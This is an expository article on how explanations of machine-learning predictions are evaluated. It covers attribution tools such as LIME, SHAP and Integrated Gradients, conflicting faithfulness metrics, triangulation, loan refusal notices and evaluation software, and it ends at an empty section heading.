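# Evaluating AI explanations with several metrics and tools: how the results are combined and how combining them misleads

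## What is being evaluated, and why one score is not enough

An explanation tool is software that produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. People use these tools because many models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they gave an output. The tools can be wrong about the model, so evaluators score explanations with metrics, which are procedures for rating the quality of an explanation or a tool as a number. They also compare what several tools produce for the same output. Both practices are called triangulation, which means judging an explanation by several tools, metrics or kinds of evidence in the hope that their errors differ.

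Explanations need evaluating because different tools can explain the same decision in conflicting ways. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial. The feature "bankruptcy" counted towards the denial in the first explanation and against it in the second. The interviewee would have trusted the model's decision given the first explanation but not the second, so trust in the decision depended on the choice of tool.

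Both explanations were feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives the numbers for an applicant who earned $92,000 and asked to borrow the same amount. The model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan received +0.33, the applicant's income −0.06 and the purpose of the loan, a venture, −0.07, so income and purpose slightly lowered the predicted risk. A rationale names only the features that mattered, without numbers. For this applicant, those might be the loan amount and renting a home.

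### What four common tools compute

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain a prediction, LIME generates many variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and LIME limits how many can be nonzero to keep the explanation short.

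*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change can depend on which features have already been revealed, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages are the attributions, and they add up to the difference between the prediction for this applicant and the average prediction.

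*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used an older method, simple gradients. This method takes the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. The derivative can be zero even for an input that mattered a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although an input of 0 would have produced a score of 0.

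Integrated Gradients, their own tool, avoids this problem by using a baseline, a reference value that stands for a feature's absence. For each feature, it averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

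The tools also differ in the access to the model they need. LIME and SHAP need only its inputs and outputs (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*), while simple gradients and Integrated Gradients require its derivatives.

To see the differences, suppose a lender's risk score adds 0.02 for each month of the loan and 0.3 for each past bankruptcy. One applicant wants a 30-month loan and has never been bankrupt. The average applicant wants a 20-month loan and has 0.1 past bankruptcies. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The other tools' results are just as easy to work out by hand.

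| Tool | Loan length | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| LIME, fitted on the raw values | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| SHAP | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | +0.60 | 0 |

Two of the tools give bankruptcy the largest number, with a plus sign, while SHAP gives it a small negative number and Integrated Gradients gives it zero. None of the tools is wrong. The gradient measures how one more bankruptcy would change the score, and SHAP measures how this applicant's clean record changed it, compared with the average record. The interviewee's contradictory explanations may or may not have arisen this way, but opposite signs alone don't show that either tool is wrong.

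### Four qualities that pull apart

Evaluators usually want an explanation to have several qualities at once. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour; Ribeiro and colleagues ask for it only locally, near the case being explained. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity is how many features the explanation uses or how widely it spreads importance over them, and lower complexity is normally better. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people expect, whether or not it is faithful.

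An explanation tool could ignore the model altogether and return the same attribution every time, giving all importance to the length of the loan. Its output would be perfectly robust, because it never changes, and as simple as an attribution can be, because it names only one feature. Loan officers would probably find it plausible too, since longer loans do carry more risk. An evaluator who measured robustness, simplicity and plausibility but not faithfulness would give the tool top marks, even though its output contains no information about the model.

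A more faithful explanation can be less robust. If a lender's model penalises any income below $40,000 and ignores income above it, then applicants on $39,900 and $40,100 should get different explanations, and a tool that smoothed the difference away would gain robustness by misdescribing the model. Making an explanation simpler can also make it less faithful, and LIME balances the two by minimising the sum of a term for unfaithfulness and a term for complexity. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the median applicant needed six features to account for 80% of the total SHAP attribution. The four largest features carried about 72% on average, so a list of only those four would be easier to read but would omit more than a quarter of the attribution.

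Plausible explanations can also be false. Pratama and Tseng used a small language model to turn the attributions for their $92,000 applicant into a paragraph. According to the paragraph, age, income and the venture loan all raised the risk, but in the attributions all three lowered it. The paragraph also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. A casual reader would still have believed it, because venture lending sounds risky. This is one audited case, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

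### Why there is no answer key

Explanations can be checked against a correct one, or ground truth, mainly where someone has built or trained a model to contain it. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, attributes the general lack of ground truth to the field not having defined "explanation" precisely enough for anyone to check an output against the definition.

The difficulty persists even when the whole model fits on one line. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. A lender might use such a function to grant the smaller of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire rise to x₁, the smaller input. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give each input one half, because the output stays at 0 unless both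 inputs rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", and no further fact about the function seems able to settle it.

Even with a fixed definition, explanations are hard to test. A common test alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the model's score drops. An unexpected result could come from a flaw in the tool, odd behavior in the model, or an altered input unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish these causes. Using models with a planted ground truth avoids this problem, but Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a tool that succeeds on such models may not succeed on real data.

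An explanation can look right to people and still depend little on what the model has learned. The developers of early image tools relied on such judgments, comparing heatmaps by eye. Chaszczewicz reports that when other researchers produced heatmaps for models trained on randomly assigned labels, which could classify no better than chance, most of the tools gave heatmaps much like those for a properly trained model.

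Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show the opposite failure, in which a correct explanation scores badly because it doesn't match human expectations. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which multiplying each weight by its pixel value explains the score exactly. They evaluated the explanations with the Pointing Game, a metric that checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box drawn around the digit. They then changed the weight on one corner pixel so that it raised the score of every digit equally. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation remained exact, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model, would do well on the same metric.

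Ghidini calls relying on human judgement a vicious cycle. People want explanations partly to discover whether a model works in a way they did not expect, but a rule that rejects surprising explanations discards the ones that would show this.

An evaluation can also, less obviously, check an explanation against another tool's output instead of against the model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a letter to a declined applicant that names the length of the loan as the strongest reason and the checking account balance as the next. The paper rates the letter as fully faithful, with perfect accuracy on values, signs and ranks. But it scores the letter against the same SHAP values used to write it, so the rating shows that the letter matches those values and doesn't test whether they describe the model correctly.

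### Triangulation

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier, because a person's true honesty or intelligence cannot be checked directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed judging a test by its pattern of agreement with other tests. It should agree with measures of the same trait, even those that use different methods, but not too closely with measures of different traits, even those that use the same method. One of their names for this approach was "methodological triangulation".

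The requirement that measures of different things give different results is easy to neglect. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's character and also took a word-association test. Courtesy as rated by peers correlated 0.74 with honesty as rated by peers, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the association test. Comparing the two methods suggests that the peer ratings mostly reflected something about the rating procedure, such as a general impression of each child. Someone who saw only the peer ratings might have concluded instead that courteous children are honest.

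Campbell and Fiske treated the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows that a measurement repeats (reliability), while agreement between two very different methods is evidence that it captures what it is supposed to capture (validity).

The idea applies fairly directly to explanations, with a quality such as faithfulness as the trait and a metric as the test. Two metrics of faithfulness ought to rank explanations alike. A faithfulness metric that closely tracks a complexity metric is suspect, because it may be measuring only how short the explanations are. Campbell and Fiske also noted that when two measures of a trait disagree, perhaps neither works, perhaps only one does, or perhaps the trait is not a single thing. The toy lender is an example of the third possibility, because "the importance of bankruptcy" covers both the effect of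 a further bankruptcy and the effect of having had none.

People often confuse three kinds of comparison. Comparing tool with tool means running LIME and SHAP, for example, on one model and one applicant and measuring how similar the attributions are. This measures tool agreement, not quality, because two tools that rest on the same mistaken assumption can agree on a wrong answer (a shared error). Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models to increase tool agreement, and noted that this does not in itself make a model more interpretable. Tool agreement is also easy to confuse with the agreement of one tool across several models, and a lender who says "the explanations agree" could mean either. Pratama and Tseng measured both, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking of features. SHAP rankings for the five component models of their system agreed at 0.78 on average, while SHAP and LIME,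 applied to the combined system, agreed at only 0.43.

Metric agreement is the extent to which two metrics rank the same set of explanations in the same order. Metrics need checking as much as tools do. In one of Wang and Wang's experiments, a widely used metric rated random attributions above those of Grad-CAM, an established image tool. That metric masks pixels in order of attribution and gives a better score when the model's performance drops quickly. Comparing two metrics tests them only when both are meant to measure the same quality. Robustness and faithfulness metrics, for example, should disagree about a constant attribution, which is perfectly robust because it is the same for every input but is not faithful to the model.

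The remaining comparison is between different kinds of evidence. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) display attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP beside if-then rules extracted from the same model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), and ask users to weigh them against what they know of the subject. One of their two case studies uses a standard set of German loan applications. The two versions of SHAP are different ways of calculating the same Shapley values, so agreement between them is close to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability. A match between rules and attributions is stronger evidence than agreement between the two versions of SHAP, because the rules record the conditions at which the trees split, while SHAP values measure changes in the model's expected prediction. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues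 caution that a count of rules does not reflect how many cases pass through the corresponding splits, so a feature can appear in many rules and still have little effect on the prediction.

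## Stating what the explanation claims and choosing metrics to test it

Faithfulness metrics all compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but they test different claims about that behaviour. Evaluators cannot tell what a good score means until they have decided which claim the explanation is meant to express.

### Three formulas and what each one tests

Let s(x) be the model's score for an input x, where a higher score means more support for the output under explanation. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class it predicted. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), rates an attribution:

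infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over many such changes. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding the results (φ·I) gives the predicted drop in score. The actual drop is s(x) − s(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

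DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics for rationales in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing models. If R is the rationale, then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency tests whether the named features alone are enough to support the output, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on them, so a large drop is good.

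Suppose a model scores 1.0 on features a, b and c together, 0.6 on a alone and 0.3 on b alone. It scores 0.7 without a and 0.6 without b.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| {b} | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

{a} is the better rationale by sufficiency and {b} by comprehensiveness, because c can partly replace a but not b. Adding c to b raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7, while adding c to a changes nothing. The score is therefore higher with a alone than with b alone, but removing b from the full input lowers it more than removing a does.

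On this model, the attribution with the lowest infidelity can rank either a or b higher, depending on the changes the metric averages over. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when removed. If the changes remove one feature at a time, an attribution with zero infidelity gives 0.3 to a and 0.4 to b. If they remove two at a time, the attributions of b and c must add up to 0.4 and those of a and c to 0.7, so a must get 0.3 more than b. Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing explanation tools each minimise infidelity for a particular kind of change. An evaluator who happens to choose the changes that suit one tool has therefore largely decided which tool scores best.

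In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their model has four features and scores 20 on the full input. They compare three attributions and use the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
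|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The one with perfect infidelity exactly predicts how the model's score changes when any single feature is removed, but the model scores only 1 out of 20 when given just that attribution's top two features. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on erratic model behaviour. But the model is invented, and the proof shows only that reversals can happen, not how often.

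### The parts of a metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness metric as three choices: a set of comparisons (altered inputs to run the model on), a rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and a rule for combining the assessments into a single number. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form and checked that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The eight metrics fall into three groups.

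| Group | Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes | Predicted drop is close to actual drop | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size, set to a baseline | Larger total attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Score falls | One comparison |
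| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Top-ranked regions of an image scrambled, in stages | Score falls early | Mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Noise added to top-ranked features | Score changes in either direction | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC (area under the curve) | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image, in stages | Score recovers early | Mean |
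| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Noise added to all the other features | Score barely changes | Mean |

The correspondence metrics treat an attribution as a numerical prediction, so they can't be used on a rationale, which has no numbers. They also differ in strictness. Doubling every attribution leaves faithfulness correlation unchanged but can make the infidelity score much worse. Correlation is therefore too lenient a test for a lender's letter that states how many points the applicant lost for each factor.

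The dependence metrics check whether disturbing the features an explanation lists as important changes the model's score. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both count a fall in the score for the explanation and a rise against it, and differ only in which comparisons they make. PGI uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. Suppose the score measures support for refusing a loan, and disturbing one feature raises it by 0.2 because that feature had been helping the applicant. This change counts as 0.2 in the explanation's favour under PGI, but 0.2 against it under comprehensiveness. An evaluator checking a list of reasons for refusal should not use PGI alone, because a good PGI result could come from listing the applicant's strengths.

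The remaining metrics leave the important features in place. Sufficiency and insertion test whether those features are enough to produce the output when everything else is removed or blurred. PGU tests the weaker claim that adding noise to the other features does not change the output much.

This scheme covers only metrics that change the model's input without changing the model. It excludes ROAR, for example, which removes the top-ranked features from the data and retrains the model.

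### Which conflicts better measurement can resolve

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of conflict between metrics.

People may define faithfulness differently and so disagree about what makes an explanation accurate. One person might require that the model's internal computation use the features the explanation names, while another might require only that removing those features lowers the model's score.

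People may also agree that the explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately but disagree about exactly what the explanation claims about that behaviour.

Two teams may also agree on exactly what to measure but get different answers because their estimates are noisy. For example, they could estimate infidelity over the same distribution of changes, one team using 20 random changes and the other 2,000.

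Better measurement resolves only conflicts between noisy indicators. If the team with 20 changes draws more, its estimate should approach the other team's. The conflict over {a} and {b} involves no measurement error, because both metrics follow exactly from five known scores. To resolve it, someone has to decide whether the reader of the explanation needs to know which features would be enough or which ones the model could not do without. Settling a conflict between rival concepts requires an argument about what faithfulness is.

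Shanklin and colleagues think their eight metrics differ mostly in how they specify what an explanation claims, for two reasons. First, all eight judge an explanation by the same kind of evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Second, explanations of these types can be interpreted as making different claims. The rationale {a} could mean that the prediction depends on a or that a is enough to support it. An attribution could be a forecast of score changes, a ranking of features, or only a way to pick the top few.

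The argument from shared evidence is weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues included a metric only if it relied on those scores and nothing else. The agreement is therefore partly a product of how they chose the metrics. Other evaluators use different evidence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which reviews how more than 300 papers evaluated explanations, lists a check that scrambles the model's internal parameters to see whether the explanation changes. Someone who regards that as the proper test of faithfulness may well hold a rival concept of it. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the kind of metric they studied, which seems right.

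The argument from unfixed claims is stronger and has some independent support. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of explanation properties, also treats how an evaluator alters the input and how they measure the response as separate choices. It finds that definitions of faithfulness for attributions vary widely.

It is less clear whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness specify a single requirement. Nauta and colleagues put checks of both kinds under completeness (the whole truth), which they separate from correctness (nothing but the truth). *ERASER* presented its metrics as measures of different varieties of interpretability. If the two specify one requirement, evaluators may be able to choose between them based on the explanation's intended use, but if they are separate requirements, a good explanation has to meet both. Either way, measuring them more carefully would not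 make them agree.

Real conflicts can also mix the categories. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of baseline may be part of the claim or a source of error, depending on the case. Setting an applicant's income to zero is correct if the claim is about having no income, but a mistake if it is about having an ordinary income. In the second case, a better baseline would remove some of the disagreement.

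### Choosing reasons for refusing a loan

US law, for example, requires a creditor who refuses a loan to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule says these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. It prescribes no method for selecting the reasons, so the creditor has to choose one, and the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lawmakers expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and they wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to catch errors in their records.

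Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application on it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

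Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure implicitly uses a faithfulness metric. The metric replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and measures how far the score falls each time. It then correlates those drops with the fraction of the notice's reasons that each group included, giving most weight to very small and very large groups. The bank's procedure always selects the notice with the highest correlation. The procedure therefore rests on several choices that need justification.

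The law helps in choosing the reference. A notice explains why the creditor refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just passed. One of two example methods in the official interpretation uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. This reference also serves the educational purpose, because it shows how far the applicant was from approval. Suppose an applicant uses 60% of their available credit, applicants who just passed use 55%, and the reference profile uses 10%. Credit use would look like a major reason for the refusal, though it hardly separates this applicant from those who just passed. The Wells Fargo procedure permits a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

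Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies a reference near the threshold. That may slightly overstate the legal support, because the other official example uses the average of all applicants. The regulation permits a near-threshold reference but doesn't require one, and the purpose of the notice is a stronger reason to use it.

How to treat interactions between features is still undecided. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But if the credit-use figure were a reporting error, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than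 correcting either listed factor. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also flawed. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would name neither. Even in the original example, this ranking gives a poor result for an applicant who corrects every factor the notice names.

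| Reasons named | Rule that selects them | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | Largest Shapley shares | 5.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | Largest effects when corrected alone | 4 |
| Credit use, delinquency | Largest effect when corrected together | 7 |

The last rule is comprehensiveness applied to the notice as a whole (credit history with delinquency does equally well). It looks like the best choice for an applicant who will act on the entire notice, and it can handle the either-or penalty if there is room to name both factors. Sufficiency selects delinquency and inquiries, since those two alone account for 5.5 of the total 9.5. The regulation gives no basis for choosing between these rules. Shanklin and colleagues say that dividing up joint effects has its own rationale, but that anyone who uses it for notices must explain why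 it should determine which reasons applicants see. They leave justifying the assessment and aggregation rules to later work, so even in such a heavily regulated setting, they find firm grounds for only one of the choices.

### From a claim to a list of metrics

A practical first step is to write the claim as a sentence that the model's behaviour could contradict. For the notice, that sentence might be "Bringing credit use and delinquency to the level of applicants who just passed would lower this applicant's risk score more than changing any other two factors." It specifies the reference, the direction of change and the number of factors to change together, so the appropriate metric is comprehensiveness with a near-threshold reference. A lender who wants to claim "these two facts alone were enough for us to refuse" needs to test sufficiency instead.

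Faithfulness is seldom the only quality that matters, and a checklist makes the others harder to forget. Nauta and colleagues provide a list of twelve properties, called Co-12, in which correctness corresponds to faithfulness, continuity to robustness, compactness to low complexity and coherence to plausibility. The right-hand column applies the list to the loan notice.

| Property | Meaning | For a refusal notice |
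|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Describes the model truthfully | Required by the official interpretation |
| Completeness | Covers enough of the model's behaviour | Required in part: the creditor may not omit a principal reason |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Needed, or identical applicants could get different reasons |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Useful, except where the model itself has a sharp threshold |
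| Contrastivity | Distinguishes this output from alternatives | Needed, since the question is why not approval |
| Covariate complexity | Uses features that people understand | Needed, and the reason for grouping features into factors |
| Compactness | Is short | Needed, since the notice lists only the principal reasons |
| Composition | Has a clear format | A matter for the letter's design |
| Confidence | Includes accurate probabilities | Not needed |
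| Context | Fits the user's needs | Needed, so that applicants can act on it or spot errors |
| Coherence | Agrees with prior knowledge | A poor criterion, because the true reason may be a surprising one |
| Controllability | Lets the user interact with it | Not applicable to a letter |

Few evaluations are this broad. Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation tool, a third offered only selected examples as evidence. Most of the papers that measured quality covered one or two of the twelve properties. Nauta and colleagues classify agreement between explanation tools as evidence of coherence, not correctness, so a lender who finds that LIME and SHAP agree has not yet tested correctness.

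These properties do not always conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that the right amount of smoothing can both lower an attribution's infidelity and make it more stable, so an evaluator who sees both properties get worse should not blame an unavoidable trade-off.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) published the broadest catalogue of metrics in *Unifying VXAI*. They merged metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, which they sorted by the quality measured, the type of explanation, and how much the metric interferes with the model or its data. They suggest starting with the type of explanation, since that rules out many metrics at once, and then picking the qualities that matter most for the purpose. When in doubt, they would put faithfulness first.

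Metrics that evaluate an individual explanation interfere less with the model and its input than metrics that evaluate a tool. The least intrusive metrics use only the explanation, or the explanation and the model's outputs. Others alter the input. A lender can apply all of these to the notices it sends. The most intrusive metrics alter the model or require a specially built test with a known answer, and they measure how a tool performs in general.

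The catalogue's coverage is uneven. Eighteen groups of metrics fully address faithfulness and twelve address plausibility, but only one addresses efficiency, and Dembinsky and colleagues found published uses of just two groups for explanations in natural language. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so they recommend comparing each result with that of a random or naive explanation. They also warn that metrics in the same category can rest on different rationales, which is why evaluators have to write down the claim before they search for metrics. A good score is also weaker evidence when the tool was built to optimise that metric. For example, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output. The software often searches for a change that is as small and plausible as possible, in which case good scores for smallness and plausibility mainly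 show that the search worked.

### An example from uncertainty attributions

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) adapted Co-12 to uncertainty attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's uncertainty. To compute these, they run a neural network many times with random parts switched off and calculate an ordinary attribution for each run. The variance of a feature's attribution across the runs is its uncertainty attribution.

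They kept four properties: correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. They dropped the other eight because those depend on users or a particular application, or raise conceptual problems when applied to uncertainty. Because the attributions are meant to explain the model's uncertainty, the correctness metric measures whether that uncertainty falls when the highest-ranked features are removed. A metric for ordinary attributions would track the predicted class's score instead.

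They also added their own property, conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty about a feature shows up in that feature's attribution. One of its two metrics sets a feature to four standard deviations above its average and checks whether the feature moves up the ranking. The other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty should spread through the network.

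Their results on a wine-quality dataset with 11 features show that the choice of metric depends on the exact claim. They measured consistency by recomputing each attribution with different random seeds. With SHAP as the underlying tool, the cosine similarity between repeated attributions was 0.96, which is nearly perfect, but the correlation between their rankings was about 0.01. The compactness scores suggest why. SHAP's uncertainty attributions had an entropy of 2.38, out of a maximum of 2.40 for 11 features, so the importance was spread almost evenly. This kept the overall pattern similar across runs, even though the order of the features was close to random. Anyone reporting the top three features would need the ranking measure, because the cosine similarity would mislead them.

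The two conveyance metrics barely correlated with each other. Schiller and colleagues take this to mean that the metrics capture different aspects of the property, but it is equally possible that one of them doesn't work. Only tests of the metrics themselves could settle this.

### What the software supplies

Evaluators rarely write these metrics from scratch. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) found 86 metrics across 17 software packages. Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, covered the most Co-12 properties, with metrics for six of the twelve. No package had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability. Two of these five properties are in the rows marked as needed for the loan notice.

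OpenXAI, a library and public leaderboard, is narrower and works on tabular data. It supplies PGI and PGU, three measures of robustness, and a synthetic dataset with known correct explanations. It also has six measures of similarity between two attributions. These measure correctness when one attribution is known to be correct, but only agreement between tools when both come from explanation tools. The formulas are the same in both cases, so the user has to keep track of which comparison produced each number.

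Not every metric in a library fits the data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, counted 27 metrics in Quantus and used five. They ruled out localisation metrics, which check whether importance falls in the right region of an image, because a table has no regions. They also excluded tests that randomise a model's parameters, which they judged better suited to deep networks, and tests of mathematical axioms, which they judged too closely tied to particular tools.

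Even the five metrics needed some setup. Quantus treats one, selectivity, as an image metric, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row of the table to look like a tiny picture. For the two robustness metrics, they had to choose how many altered copies of each row to use (20) and how large the changes should be (0.01 to 0.05). A change of 0.03 makes sense for a rescaled income, but no real applicant has a value of 0.03 in a yes-or-no column such as "rents a home". Users have to decide how to treat such columns.

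Accepting the default settings also means choosing which claim to test. Le and colleagues computed infidelity for three explanations of one handwritten digit, using the original code and three packages, all with default settings.

| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Simple gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
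| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four rank the tools in the same order, which is reassuring, though only for one digit. But the gaps differ widely. The simple gradient is about 216 times worse than Integrated Gradients in Quantus and only 1.3 times worse in Captum. Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the packages' different default changes to the input. If so, the four figures in each column measure different quantities, and averaging them would not produce a better estimate.

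## Testing the metrics before relying on them

A metric can test the right claim and still measure it badly. Evaluators can check for this in four ways. The easiest is to score some worthless explanations and see whether they do badly. The next easiest is to disturb the input or the model and see how the scores change. Evaluators can also compare scores with one another, as psychologists do with their tests, and can try the metric on a model that someone has set up so that the correct explanation is known. Two metrics that pass every check may still conflict, because metrics that test different claims can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues showed.

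### Scoring worthless explanations

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ran 14 metrics on nine real tools and three dummy tools that produce heatmaps without explaining anything. One dummy gave each pixel a random number, another was an edge detector, and the third always drew the same blob in the middle of the picture. The test used 2,000 images from each of two standard collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

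A dummy shouldn't come last on every metric. The blob, for example, is perfectly robust.

| Quality | How a sound metric would rank the dummies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Blob badly, because it spreads importance widely | All three metrics did this |
| Robustness | Blob first, random map and edge detector badly | Two metrics did this, but Local Lipschitz Estimate ranked the edge detector among the best |
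| Dependence on the model | All three badly | Both metrics ranked the blob and edge detector badly, but the random map did well |
| Faithfulness | All three badly | None of the six metrics did this for every model and dataset |

The metrics in the third row check whether an explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's parameters or asks about a different class. The random map did well on them because it changes on every run. An evaluator can catch this by running a tool twice on the unaltered model. If the two explanations differ, a change after scrambling is weak evidence that the explanation depends on the model's parameters.

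The results for the faithfulness metrics are the most worrying, because evaluators use these metrics more than any others. Pixel-Flipping and Selectivity replace pixels or patches in order of attribution and track how the model's score falls. Both ranked the random map well for ResNet-50, one of the two image classifiers, probably because black specks scattered across a picture spoil it quickly, whichever pixels they cover. Stassin and colleagues noticed that gradient-based tools, whose maps are also speckled, usually beat other tools on such metrics. They advise using these metrics only to compare tools whose maps look alike.

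Stassin and colleagues also tested the effect of the baseline by replacing pixels with black, white or two kinds of random value and comparing the resulting rankings of the tools. Selectivity gave similar rankings each time, with correlations above 0.85. For Pixel-Flipping, some correlations were below 0.2, so a tool's rank depended largely on the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites another experiment in which the rankings of six tools changed with the baseline. A metric that passes the dummy test with one baseline therefore needs testing again with any other baseline the evaluator plans to use.

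Later work has found the same weakness in other metrics and has begun to include the check in ordinary evaluations. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), the noise-based metrics PGI and PGU both ranked random explanations particularly well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports each faithfulness score beside the score for random attributions, which was about 0. SHAP averaged about 0.62 on a housing dataset and between 0.20 and 0.35 on a wine-quality dataset. The comparison shows that even the wine-quality scores, which could look like failures on their own, are well above chance.

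For a loan model, a convenient dummy explanation is the tool's own attributions, shuffled among the features. Shuffling keeps the same numbers, so the complexity doesn't change, and any difference in the faithfulness score must come from which feature got which number.

### Slight noise and severe disruption

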